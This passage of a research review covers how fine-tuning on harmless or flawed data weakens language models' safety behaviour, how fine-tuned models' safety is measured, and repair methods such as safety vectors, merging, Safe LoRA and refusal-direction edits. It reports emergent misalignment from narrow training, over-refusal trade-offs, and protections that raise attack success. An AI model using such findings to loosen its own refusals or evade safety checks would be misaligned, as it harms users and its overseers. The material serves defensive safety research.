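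One reply is that the updates are not random, because some training examples happen to push strongly against safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* accepts that such examples can cause the damage but finds that it can also occur without them, so a developer could remove every suspicious example and still end up with a less safe model. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues examine how closely the new data resemble the data the model's maker used for safety training.

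*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the directions with the strongest effect on harmful behaviour also strongly affect useful behaviour, and that harmful and useful prompts produce overlapping patterns of activation. Training on a new task would then change these directions, because the task depends on them. For the same reason, a developer cannot simply freeze them and let the model learn with the rest.

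This finding is compatible with the success of Cao and colleagues' probe. A probe needs only one direction in which harmful and harmless requests differ, and the requests can overlap in most of the others. It can therefore detect harmfulness from a model's activations even if no separate part of the model handles safety.

### Curvature and the pace of the damage

Springer and colleagues offer a more mathematical explanation of how training could reach safety directions that it initially avoids. They argue that the path of training bends. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Imagine a model with two weights, *x* and *y*, both starting at zero, whose safety depends only on *y*. Its loss on the new task is

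loss = −*x* − *xy*.

At the start, changing *y* has no effect on the loss, so training changes only *x* and the model's safety seems secure. But as *x* grows, increasing *y* also begins to lower the loss. Early in training, at time *t*, *x* is roughly *t* and *y* is roughly *t*²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to *y*², it grows as *t*⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

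Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof assumes that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, that training initially points away from them, and that the curvature of the task's loss bends the path back towards them. Under these conditions, damage to safety early in training grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time. A developer who checks only the first training step would wrongly expect safety to hold.

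Their experiments support only part of this account. In two small models, they found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along those directions. With full fine-tuning, this score mostly distinguished the datasets that did a lot of damage from those that did little, but with LoRA it did not. They did not measure how much the path bent, because that would have taken too much computation.

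They also call the damage inevitable, but this applies only where the theorem's conditions hold. In their own results, Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training on maths problems or conversation summaries and 1.10 after.

Other researchers describe a gradual drift in the model's internal signal for refusal over repeated passes through harmless data, but Cao and colleagues' checkpoints suggest that much of the damage comes early. Among runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points in 200 steps, with 9 of those points appearing by step 25. If growth had followed *t*⁴ throughout, only about 0.02% of the final increase would have appeared by then. These results don't refute Springer and colleagues' theorem, which sets a minimum and concerns the probability of safe answers, but they do mean that a developer can't assume a short training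 run is safe.

*Objective Matters* (2026) compared six training objectives and found that the choice made little difference to safety after a small amount of training. With more training, it strongly affected how well the models resisted attacks.

### Answering what the model used to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the gap between the answer a model would have given before fine-tuning and the answer in the training data. For example, a model might refuse a pharmacist's question about lethal doses, and the developer might train it to give a careful professional answer. The question and answer are both harmless, but the model is learning to answer where it would have refused. It may then also answer requests that it should still refuse.

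Whether this happens depends partly on the size of the gap, which the team estimated from how often the original model refused the training prompts. A large gap was not enough by itself. In two experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the original model refused 91% of the training prompts in the first and 94% in the second. After fine-tuning, the first model answered 69% of harmful test requests and the second answered 5%, counting any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. The second model's training prompts shared a superficial pattern, so it could learn a narrow exception instead of learning to refuse less in general, as the first model did. Each condition had only one run, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

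This creates a problem for developers who want to reduce over-refusal. A clinic for people who use drugs might train its chatbot on hundreds of varied questions that the starting model wrongly refuses. The variety helps the chatbot handle new questions, but by this account it could also weaken refusals that the clinic wants to keep. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a small trade-off of this kind when they added harmless prompts to their political chatbot's training data, though the many refusals in the same data probably limited the damage.

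The gap account fits the evidence that models still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning well, since a model can learn to refuse less without losing this ability. It explains the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca less well, because a chat model presumably refuses few of Alpaca's everyday instructions even before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary harmless data did relatively little damage in their tests. They also note that content filters flag some examples in supposedly harmless datasets, so stray unsafe examples may explain part of the damage that other teams found.

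These accounts cover different parts of the problem. The best-supported one is that fine-tuning changes the link between recognising harm and refusing. Researchers have not established why some harmless datasets change that link much more than others. One possibility is that general instruction data train the model to start almost any reply by helping, whereas maths and exam questions teach a habit that applies to fewer requests.

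### Flawed data and broad misbehaviour

Some training data look ordinary but contain bad work or bad advice. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training.

Training on bad professional advice can have similar results. Springer and colleagues trained models on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice, then tested them on general harmful requests. With LoRA, the financial advice raised Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 4.71 out of 5, close to the 4.89 from openly harmful data. The medical advice raised it to 2.46, while random Alpaca examples raised it only to 1.31.

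These datasets contained deliberately bad advice, so the experiment does not show what training on a hospital's or bank's own records would do. But real records can be flawed too. The HealthCareMagic-100k collection, for example, contains many unsafe answers. A chatbot trained on such answers could give poor medical advice, and the damage might extend to requests that have nothing to do with medicine.

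Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning led to much worse behaviour on some test questions than on others. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which may be how the misbehaviour spreads.

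## Measuring the safety of a fine-tuned model

When a chatbot's refusal rate falls after fine-tuning, the size of the fall depends on the chatbot, which requests the testers chose, how the model generated its answers and who judged them. Almost all published measurements start from instruction-tuned models.

### How a safety score is made

The tester first chooses a set of harmful prompts. SORRY-Bench, a common choice in studies of fine-tuning, has 440 prompts, ten on each of 44 subjects ranging from terrorism to unqualified financial advice. Each subject counts equally towards the average score, but a lender's customers ask about money far more often than about terrorism, so the average may be a poor guide to the lender's risks.

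The model then answers the prompts under particular settings, including the temperature, *T*, which controls how random the answers are. The model picks the next token *v* with a probability proportional to *p*(*v*)^(1/*T*), where *p*(*v*) is the token's original probability. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 60% as its first word and "Sure" 40%. At temperature 0 it always begins with "Sorry", but at 0.7 it begins with "Sure" about 36% of the time. A developer who tests at 0 and deploys at 0.7 would not see the answers that begin with "Sure" during testing.

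At temperature 0, a model can get stuck repeating itself and never reach an answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a model that sometimes did this, but with random sampling it answered 97.1% of the prompts. Testers also limit the length of answers, which can cut an answer off before it becomes harmful.

Finally, a judge labels each answer, and the score is the share it labels unsafe. The judge is usually another language model, since people take too long to read thousands of answers. Some judges check whether the fine-tuned model complied with the request, and others check whether the answer is harmful.

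These two kinds of judge can disagree. Suppose a customer who has lost their job asks a bank's chatbot whether to stop paying the mortgage. It replies, "Don't stop without speaking to your lender. Missed payments damage your credit record, and the lender may accept lower payments for a while." A refusal judge counts this as compliance because the chatbot gave advice, so the reply fails a test where the only right response is to refuse. A harmfulness judge passes it because the advice isn't dangerous. Both judges would have passed "I can't help with that", but the customer would have been worse off.

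### Disagreement between judges

The wording of a judge's instructions can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same answers with 12 versions of its instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points. Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which wording was right.

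Judges also disagree about the safety of the kind of advice that specialised chatbots give. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge answers to two groups of prompts. One group concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges agreed on whether the English answers were safe 74% of the time for the first group and 92% for the second.

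An agreement of 74% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because judges that nearly always answer "safe" will often agree by chance. Two judges that each call 95% of answers safe at random would agree on 90.5% of them. The team therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.60 for violence and similar subjects but −0.04 for regulated advice and decisions. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the regulated answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A majority vote would not settle that disagreement, because the judges were applying different policies, so a bank has to write its own policy and check that its judge follows it.

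The choice of judge matters less in some experiments. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges agreed with the main one on 85% to 91% of 467 answers to harmful prompts. The protected model's compliance rate ranged from 2.0% to 2.8% across all four judges. Judges probably disagree less when a model refuses almost every harmful prompt.

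### Five passes through the training data

The evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety comes largely from short training runs with somewhat arbitrary settings. In a separate study from the same Canadian research council, on measuring safety alongside capability, Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead looked for the versions that a developer would want to use. They trained four instruction-tuned models on each of five harmless datasets with each of four LoRA settings, saving a version after each of five passes through the data. They tested the resulting 400 versions on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, using the guard model Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

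Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the team could also measure how well each model had learned its task. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful, before training and from the most accurate version of the model for each task.

| Model | Before training | Maths problems | Science reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false reading |
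|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two worst results, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, are misleading. The models had learned to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when the prompt was a harmful request. A reply of "C" to someone who wants to poison a teacher is useless but harmless. Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe, probably because its training data contained few like them.

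Llama Guard labelled two very different answers to the same prompt as unsafe. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, the original Llama 3.1 8B said it couldn't help and then gave cleaning tips anyway. After training on true-or-false questions, the model replied "FALSE" to the same request.

In the table, only those two Qwen versions and the smallest Llama trained on true-or-false questions are more than 3 points more harmful than their starting models. Qwen3 4B, by far the most harmful of the four at the start, became much safer on three of the tasks. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two training passes and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. The team could not explain the fall. The most accurate version usually came from the last pass, so a developer would probably deploy a safer version than the one a short experiment would test.

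These results count against the claim that fine-tuning always makes a model less safe. But refusals fell sharply in other experiments, such as those by Qi and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues. *SafeTune* reports that 15 of 16 models refused fewer harmful requests after a single pass through harmless data, with changes ranging from almost nothing to a fall of 64.5 percentage points. *SafeTune* measured refusals after one pass, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly measured harmful content over five passes. Both could be right, since a model may refuse less often without giving many more dangerous answers.

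Measures of refusal and harm can give different results for the same model. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the Alpaca instructions, became less harmful between the first and fifth passes according to Llama Guard, but complied with more requests according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 plainly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The disagreements between tests in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* are therefore not unusual. In *SafeTune*, one medical model refused 79.5% of requests on one test and 22.1% on another.

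### Luck in training and answering

The random seed alone can change a model's safety score, as it did in Cao and colleagues' repeated runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on the Alpaca and Dolly instructions, using five random seeds for each combination. Additional runs brought the total to 150 versions, and they tested each on SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

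Fine-tuning increased compliance for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. At a temperature of 0.7, after four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A developer who compared two repair methods using one run of each could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

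Results also varied when the team tested the same version five times, and generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one version of Llama produced a rebuke in one run and racist abuse in another. The higher temperature raised Llama's average compliance slightly but made no clear difference to Mistral's.

Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose or stayed high as training continued, unlike the harmfulness scores in the five-pass experiments. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference, because compliance also rose in the later study's small Llama while harmfulness fell. Fraser and colleagues also used a learning rate a tenth as large.

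The paper also leaves some doubt about which versions of the models the team fine-tuned, because it describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the download pages of the base versions. If the team started from base models, some of the increase in compliance came from the models learning to answer questions at all.

### Guard models in other languages

A guard model's safety labels can change because a chatbot's style has changed, even if its safety has not. This is a particular concern when nobody on the team can read the language of the answers. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested for this problem with Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual chat model. They trained it on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, using three random seeds. They then used Qwen3Guard to label the trained model's answers to 291 harmful prompts in each language.

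The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, but the team detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose by about as much when the training data contained no Korean, so a developer cannot safely limit testing to the languages in the training data.

To check the guard, the team recruited three native Korean speakers to read answers from before and after one training run, without knowing which were which. The guard's estimate for that run was a rise of 14.1 points, while the readers' estimates were 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One author had found no clear rise in smaller samples. Together, the readings suggest that the model became less safe, but by less than the guard's estimate.

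After training, the guard also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts. If that increase came entirely from the model's new style, subtracting it would reduce the rise on harmful prompts from 12.7 points (the average over the three seeds) to 7.2. This correction is rough because the harmless prompts were written to look alarming, and nobody read the answers to check whether the guard was wrong to flag them.

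Nikkumbh and colleagues then asked whether training had simply damaged the model, because its score on ordinary tasks had fallen from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7. They made random changes to the weights that were as large as the changes from fine-tuning. These moved the Korean rate by only 0.3 points in either direction, so the size of the weight changes could not explain the rise.

They also applied only a quarter of the fine-tuning update. The Korean rate still rose by 4.0 points, with no detectable fall in the task score. But after they subtracted the guard's change on harmless prompts, the remaining rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

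In a last control, training the model to summarise news did improve its summaries. The Korean rate rose by 4.5 points, with no change on harmless prompts. General ability still fell, so damage may have contributed to the rise. Together, though, the controls make it unlikely that the whole effect was due to general damage or a quirk of the guard.

The evidence from a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, is weaker. The guard's Korean rate rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of the four human readers detected a rise. The team calls the rise likely but not established.

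### A before-and-after test

A clinic can avoid most of these problems if it plans its test before fine-tuning. It should save the starting model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, then test the fine-tuned model with the same prompts, system prompt, temperature and judge. If the clinic starts from a true base model, it should instead compare the fine-tuned model with the first version it trained to refuse, or with the instruction-tuned version from the model's maker.

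The prompts should include general harmful requests, harmful requests specific to the clinic's work, and harmless requests that resemble both. General requests alone would not have revealed that the lending assistant had stopped refusing requests for unfair loan decisions. The harmless requests measure over-refusal and show whether the judge has begun to penalise the model's new style. Each set should be written in every language patients use.

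The clinic should also measure medical accuracy on the same versions and check that the answers to the safety prompts are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Reading 50 answers would also reveal a model that replies to everything with "C". If the model is meant to give such short answers, the team suggests rewriting the harmful prompts in the same format.

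At least two automatic judges should label the answers, one for compliance and one for harm. People who know the language and the subject should then read a sample without knowing which version wrote each answer. They can save time by starting with the prompts on which the guard's verdict changed. One of Nikkumbh and colleagues' readers examined 225 Korean prompts. The verdict had changed on 53 of them, and these accounted for almost all of the rise that the reader found. The clinic should still sample the rest, because a judge can miss the same fault in both versions.

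Using the same prompts twice also simplifies the statistics. Suppose that of 500 answers, 20 change from safe to unsafe and 8 change from unsafe to safe, so the unsafe rate rises by 2.4 points. If fine-tuning had no effect, each of the 28 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.6% of the time. This calculation, known as McNemar's test, suggests that the rise is real for this version of the model. It does not show that another training run would have the same result, so the clinic should repeat the training with several seeds if it can. It should also run the test more than once on the version it will deploy, at the temperature setting it will use with patients. This need not be expensive for small models. Nikkumbh and colleagues did their main training runs on a laptop and spent $39.60 on cloud computing.

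Finally, the test should include whole conversations. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) uses three-turn conversations in Japanese to test whether models keep to medical ethics under pressure. Qwen3 8B scored 5.60 for safety, and a medical model fine-tuned from it scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Several medical models scored below 4.0 by the third turn, while many commercial models hardly declined.

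*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) similarly compared another medical version of Qwen3 8B with its starting model. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, including how it handled contradictory information and whether patients' demographic details affected its answers. A clinic could build such tests from its own patients' questions, for example by writing a conversation in which a patient mentions a drug allergy in the first message and asks for that drug in the fifth.

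## Keeping or restoring safety after fine-tuning

Developers can protect a model's safety in five ways: by selecting the training data, by intervening during training, by editing the finished weights, by training the finished model against harmful answers (unlearning), and by adjusting its activations while it answers. Their options depend mostly on what they have access to. A clinic that downloads someone else's medical chatbot usually has the weights but not the training data, so it can't use the first two. Most of the methods also assume that the starting model was instruction-tuned and already refused harmful requests.

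### Selecting and mixing the training data

The simplest protection is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. The developer needs a few hundred good examples, preferably from the chatbot's field.

A developer can also remove the harmless examples most likely to weaken refusals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, take 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and calculate the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. This gives a "compliance" direction, *v*. Each training example then gets the score

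score = (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer) · *v*,

so an example scores highly if it would push the model strongly towards compliance.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with and without the riskiest fifth. The original model gave harmful answers to 11.0% of one set of harmful prompts. Training on Alpaca raised this to 61.8% without filtering and 32.5% with it. For Dolly, the figures were 80.5% and 47.0%. Filtering helped, but harmful answers were still about three times as common as before fine-tuning with Alpaca, and more than four times as common with Dolly.

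Much stricter selection worked better. The same model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the prompts after training on only the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores, compared with 21.5% after training on 1,000 random examples. However, the riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, which may be what a chatbot needs to learn from.

### Constraining the training

Other methods change the training itself. Some remove the part of each update that conflicts with safety, and others penalise the model for moving too far from a safe reference. *AsFT*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model to define a direction. Moving the weights along this direction preserved safety, but moving them at right angles to it quickly made the model less safe, so the method restricts movement at right angles.

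The developer needs the fine-tuning data, control of the training software and time to repeat the training, which may take hours. Many of these methods also need safety examples or a reference model.

Related methods strengthen the model during safety training, before anyone fine-tunes it for a task. *Antibody* (2026) points out that this requires computation only once, however many specialised models follow, but that the protection cannot adapt to the data each developer later uses.

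### Adding a safety vector

Editing finished weights can take seconds. A safety vector is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of the same model without that training. The developer adds some of it to the fine-tuned model:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + α × safety vector,

where α sets the strength. This requires the fine-tuned weights and two reference models with the same structure and origin, but no training data.

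Suppose a model has two weights. Safety training changed them from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.5, 1.8), so the safety vector is (0.5, −0.2). Fine-tuning for a clinic then moved them to (1.3, 2.6). The first weight lost 0.2 of the 0.5 it had gained in safety training.

With α = 0.4, the repaired weights are (1.5, 2.52). The first weight is back where safety training left it, and the second keeps most of its change from training on the clinic's data. With α = 1, the weights are (1.8, 2.4). The first overshoots to a value it had in neither model, and the second loses a quarter of its medical change. A real model has billions of weights that work together, so overcorrecting like this can damage both its medical knowledge and its refusals.

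### Merging two models

Merging blends the model from before fine-tuning with the one from after:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights.

In the example above, λ = 0.5 gives (1.4, 2.2). Each merged weight lies between its original and fine-tuned values, so it cannot overshoot either, but merging undoes half of the change made by fine-tuning. The developer needs only the original model and a way to choose λ.

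Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested merging on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they call the "base model" although it was already instruction-tuned. After fine-tuning on conversations between patients and doctors, the model gave harmful answers to 38.9% of one set of harmful requests, up from 1.2%. Merging it with the original model cut this to 4.1%. The fine-tuned and merged models both scored 0.57 on the medical task, up from 0.52 before fine-tuning. That score measures how closely the answers resemble reference answers, so it is weak evidence that the medical advice was still correct.

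The best values of λ were around 0.5 to 0.6. Two merging methods more elaborate than a simple average left the harmful rate at 23% to 24%, so a developer has good reason to try the simple average first.

### Safe LoRA's projection

Merging treats every part of the model alike. Safe LoRA, by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), changes only the layers where the LoRA update looks suspicious. For each layer, it takes the difference between the maker's instruction-tuned weights and the base weights, *V*, and calculates

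*C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖,

where ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of *V*'s squared entries. Multiplying the LoRA update, Δ*W*, by *C* keeps mainly the part that lies along the directions the maker's training changed most. If Δ*W* and *C*Δ*W* are less similar than a chosen threshold, Safe LoRA replaces the first with the second. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

With one safety direction, (0.6, 0.8), a LoRA update of (1.0, −0.5) has a component of (0.12, 0.16) along that direction. The cosine similarity between the update and this component is about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.3, the component would therefore replace the update, and the layer would lose most of what it had learned.

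The similarity test ignores the sign of the update. An update of (−0.6, −0.8) would directly reverse the safety training, but projection leaves it unchanged, so Safe LoRA would keep it. The method therefore depends on harmful updates mostly moving away from the safety direction instead of straight back along it. *AsFT* broadly reports this pattern.

Hsu and colleagues had to replace the updates in about 11% of layers for Llama 2 7B Chat and up to 35% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The Llama 2 model scored 1.05 for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, after they trained it on Alpaca and applied the projection. The method needs the maker's base and chat models but no extra data or training.

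### Unlearning and steering

Unlearning trains the finished model to make harmful answers less likely. One common method, negative preference optimisation, resembles DPO without the preferred answers. The developer needs a set of harmful answers to train against and a set of good ones to preserve. Unlearning is therefore better suited to stopping a model from answering malware requests than to removing subtle bias from loan decisions, since a lender would struggle to list every form that bias might take.

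Seth and colleagues warn that unlearning may suppress harmful behaviour without erasing it, and cite research in which light fine-tuning brought such behaviour back. A clinic that updates its chatbot every few months would have to retest it after each update.

Seth and colleagues also used steering on the credit-risk assistant. To steer a model, the developer needs control of the software that runs it and example prompts to calculate the adjustment. The protection is lost if somebody copies the weights and runs them with different software.

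### SafeTune's comparison

Researchers usually test a safety repair on a model they damaged themselves and choose their own judge, so their results are hard to compare. Seth and colleagues built the *SafeTune* library, released in September 2026, partly to solve this problem. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, making one pass through harmless data, and then averaged each model's refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests.

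Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. Maths data lowered refusals by at most 5.6 percentage points, while Dolly's general instructions lowered them by 26 to 44 points in all four models. Coding data lowered refusals by only 0.3 points in Qwen3 4B but by 64.5 in Llama 3.2 3B. Medical data lowered them by 16 and 24 points in the two Llama models, and legal data by 28 and 36.

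The team compared three kinds of repair on four of the damaged models. The table shows average refusal rates.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Safety vector added | Constrained training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
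| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector worked best where fine-tuning had done little damage, and the slower methods worked better elsewhere. But the comparison favours constrained training, because it started again from the undamaged model while the other two methods had to repair a damaged one. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

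Several repaired models refused more than the original. This is unsurprising for those repaired with the safety vector, which was made by giving the instruction-tuned model extra preference training, so it could add safety that the original never had.

The table includes only the best constrained method. Seven others, including AsFT and SAP (which uses a "safety probe" to steer updates away from harmful directions), barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. They also transferred poorly between model families, with average refusal rates of 22% or less. A developer could spend hours retraining a chatbot with a published safety method and gain almost no safety.

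The best constrained method also preserved the skills the developer wanted. Its accuracy exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning by 8.9 points on maths problems and by 10.1 points on law exam questions. Another method, SCRUB, reduced maths accuracy to zero, a loss that a test of refusals alone would not have shown.

### Repairing a medical chatbot

The clinical assistant described earlier, a version of Llama 3.2 3B, shows how much the strength of a repair matters. Seth and colleagues tested it on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests, and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

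| Version | HarmBench refused | AdvBench refused | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMERGE blends the fine-tuned model with a safer one only in selected layers. It took 4.3 seconds and gave the best balance of safety and accuracy. It raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of what fine-tuning had removed, while medical accuracy held steady. RESTA, another way of adding a safety vector, lowered both AdvBench refusals and medical accuracy, even though the team had calibrated its strength.

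In a separate run, the team added a safety vector at full strength without calibrating it. The refusal rate fell to 13.5%, and medical accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The vector had probably damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write a proper refusal.

The successful repair also changed some answers in ways that a refusal rate does not capture. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, the damaged model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the repaired one clearly refused. Not every one of the team's 18 sample requests got a better answer after the repair, so a clinic would still need other safeguards.

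### When protection makes a model less safe

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) found that protective training can do far more harm than ordinary fine-tuning. It measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on harmless data. The share was 4.5% before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.0% | 81.0% |
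| Vaccine | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| The paper's own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine slightly disturbs the model's internal representations during training, in whatever direction most increases the loss, so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances. If the training data pair harmful requests with refusals, the disturbance makes refusing harder, and the model learns to refuse anyway. A medical dataset with no harmful requests doesn't teach the model to refuse despite the disturbance. The researchers argue that the disturbance then pushes the model towards harmful behaviour.

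This seems to conflict with *SafeTune*, which credits strong results to "SafeGrad/Vaccine". But that label combines two methods, and the main comparison credits only SafeGrad, which alters conflicting updates. The good results may therefore be weak evidence about Vaccine. They also come from maths, legal and coding data, while the ICML paper's figures for Vaccine are for medicine and finance. One project counted refusals and the other successful attacks.

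When Vaccine is applied also matters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, class it as a defence applied before a developer fine-tunes the model. *SafeTune*'s example code runs it during fine-tuning on maths problems, so timing cannot fully explain the conflict. Li, Liu and colleagues also found Vaccine the most unstable of the three defences they tested against attackers who edit a model's weights. It helped in some cases and made the attack much more effective in others.

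The ICML researchers' own method penalises the model when its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of the original, even under disturbances chosen to maximise the difference. It also keeps activations steady in the layers that fine-tuning changes most. The method kept harmful answers at or below their original level and improved coding, but other teams have not yet tested it as widely as the methods it outperformed. Developers using any protective method should also fine-tune once without it, because otherwise they cannot tell whether it helped.

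### Putting back the refusal direction

Two methods from November 2026 repair a fine-tuned model's weights without further training. Both use a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues introduce SPECTRA. It takes the refusal direction, *r*, from the safety-trained starting model and writes it into selected weights of the fine-tuned one:

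new *W* = *W* + α *r* *r*ᵀ *W̃*.

*W̃* is the part of the weight matrix *W* that is most active on harmful prompts. The edit changes the layer's output from *h* to *h* + β*r*, where β depends on how much of *h* lies in the part of the space that harmful prompts use. For example, if a harmful request gave β = 2 and a harmless one gave β = 0.1, the edit would push the first strongly towards refusal and barely affect the second.

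Adding the starting model's refusal direction worked better than adding the fine-tuned model's own. In an early test of a simpler form of the edit on a medical version of Llama 2, an automated attack succeeded 31% of the time without the edit, 25% with the medical model's own direction added, and 4% with the starting model's.

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five specialised models that other people had published. In a financial version of Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful finance requests that succeeded fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. In a medical version of Llama 2, the share for harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6%. A financial version of Llama 2 improved only from 8.5% to 7.1%. These gains are encouraging because SPECTRA used no safety data from any of the models' three fields.

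The three Llama models already refused all 100 plain harmful requests before the repair, so SPECTRA mostly improved their resistance to attacks and to harmful requests in their own fields. The team also had to tune the method's settings for each model. The financial Gemma lost 5 points on a reading test, the largest drop in general ability.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use a similar update,

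Δ*W* = λ *v* (*v*ᵀ*W*),

where *v* is a safety direction from the instruction-tuned model. It has rank 1, so a developer can store it as a tiny LoRA adapter and remove it if it causes trouble. Calculating the adapter takes one or two minutes on a single older chip for the small models, and it can then patch any model with the same starting point. That would suit an organisation that hosts dozens of community chatbots.

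Their tests included eight public models derived from Llama 3.2 1B. The adapter raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the instruction-tuned model's 55.8. But three of the eight got worse with the adapter when the team also counted cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability. The labels were also noisy, since the three AI judges all agreed on only 22.4% of answers, and using a single judge could turn the safety gain into a loss. The adapter probably improves safety on average, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

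### Good judgement or blanket refusal

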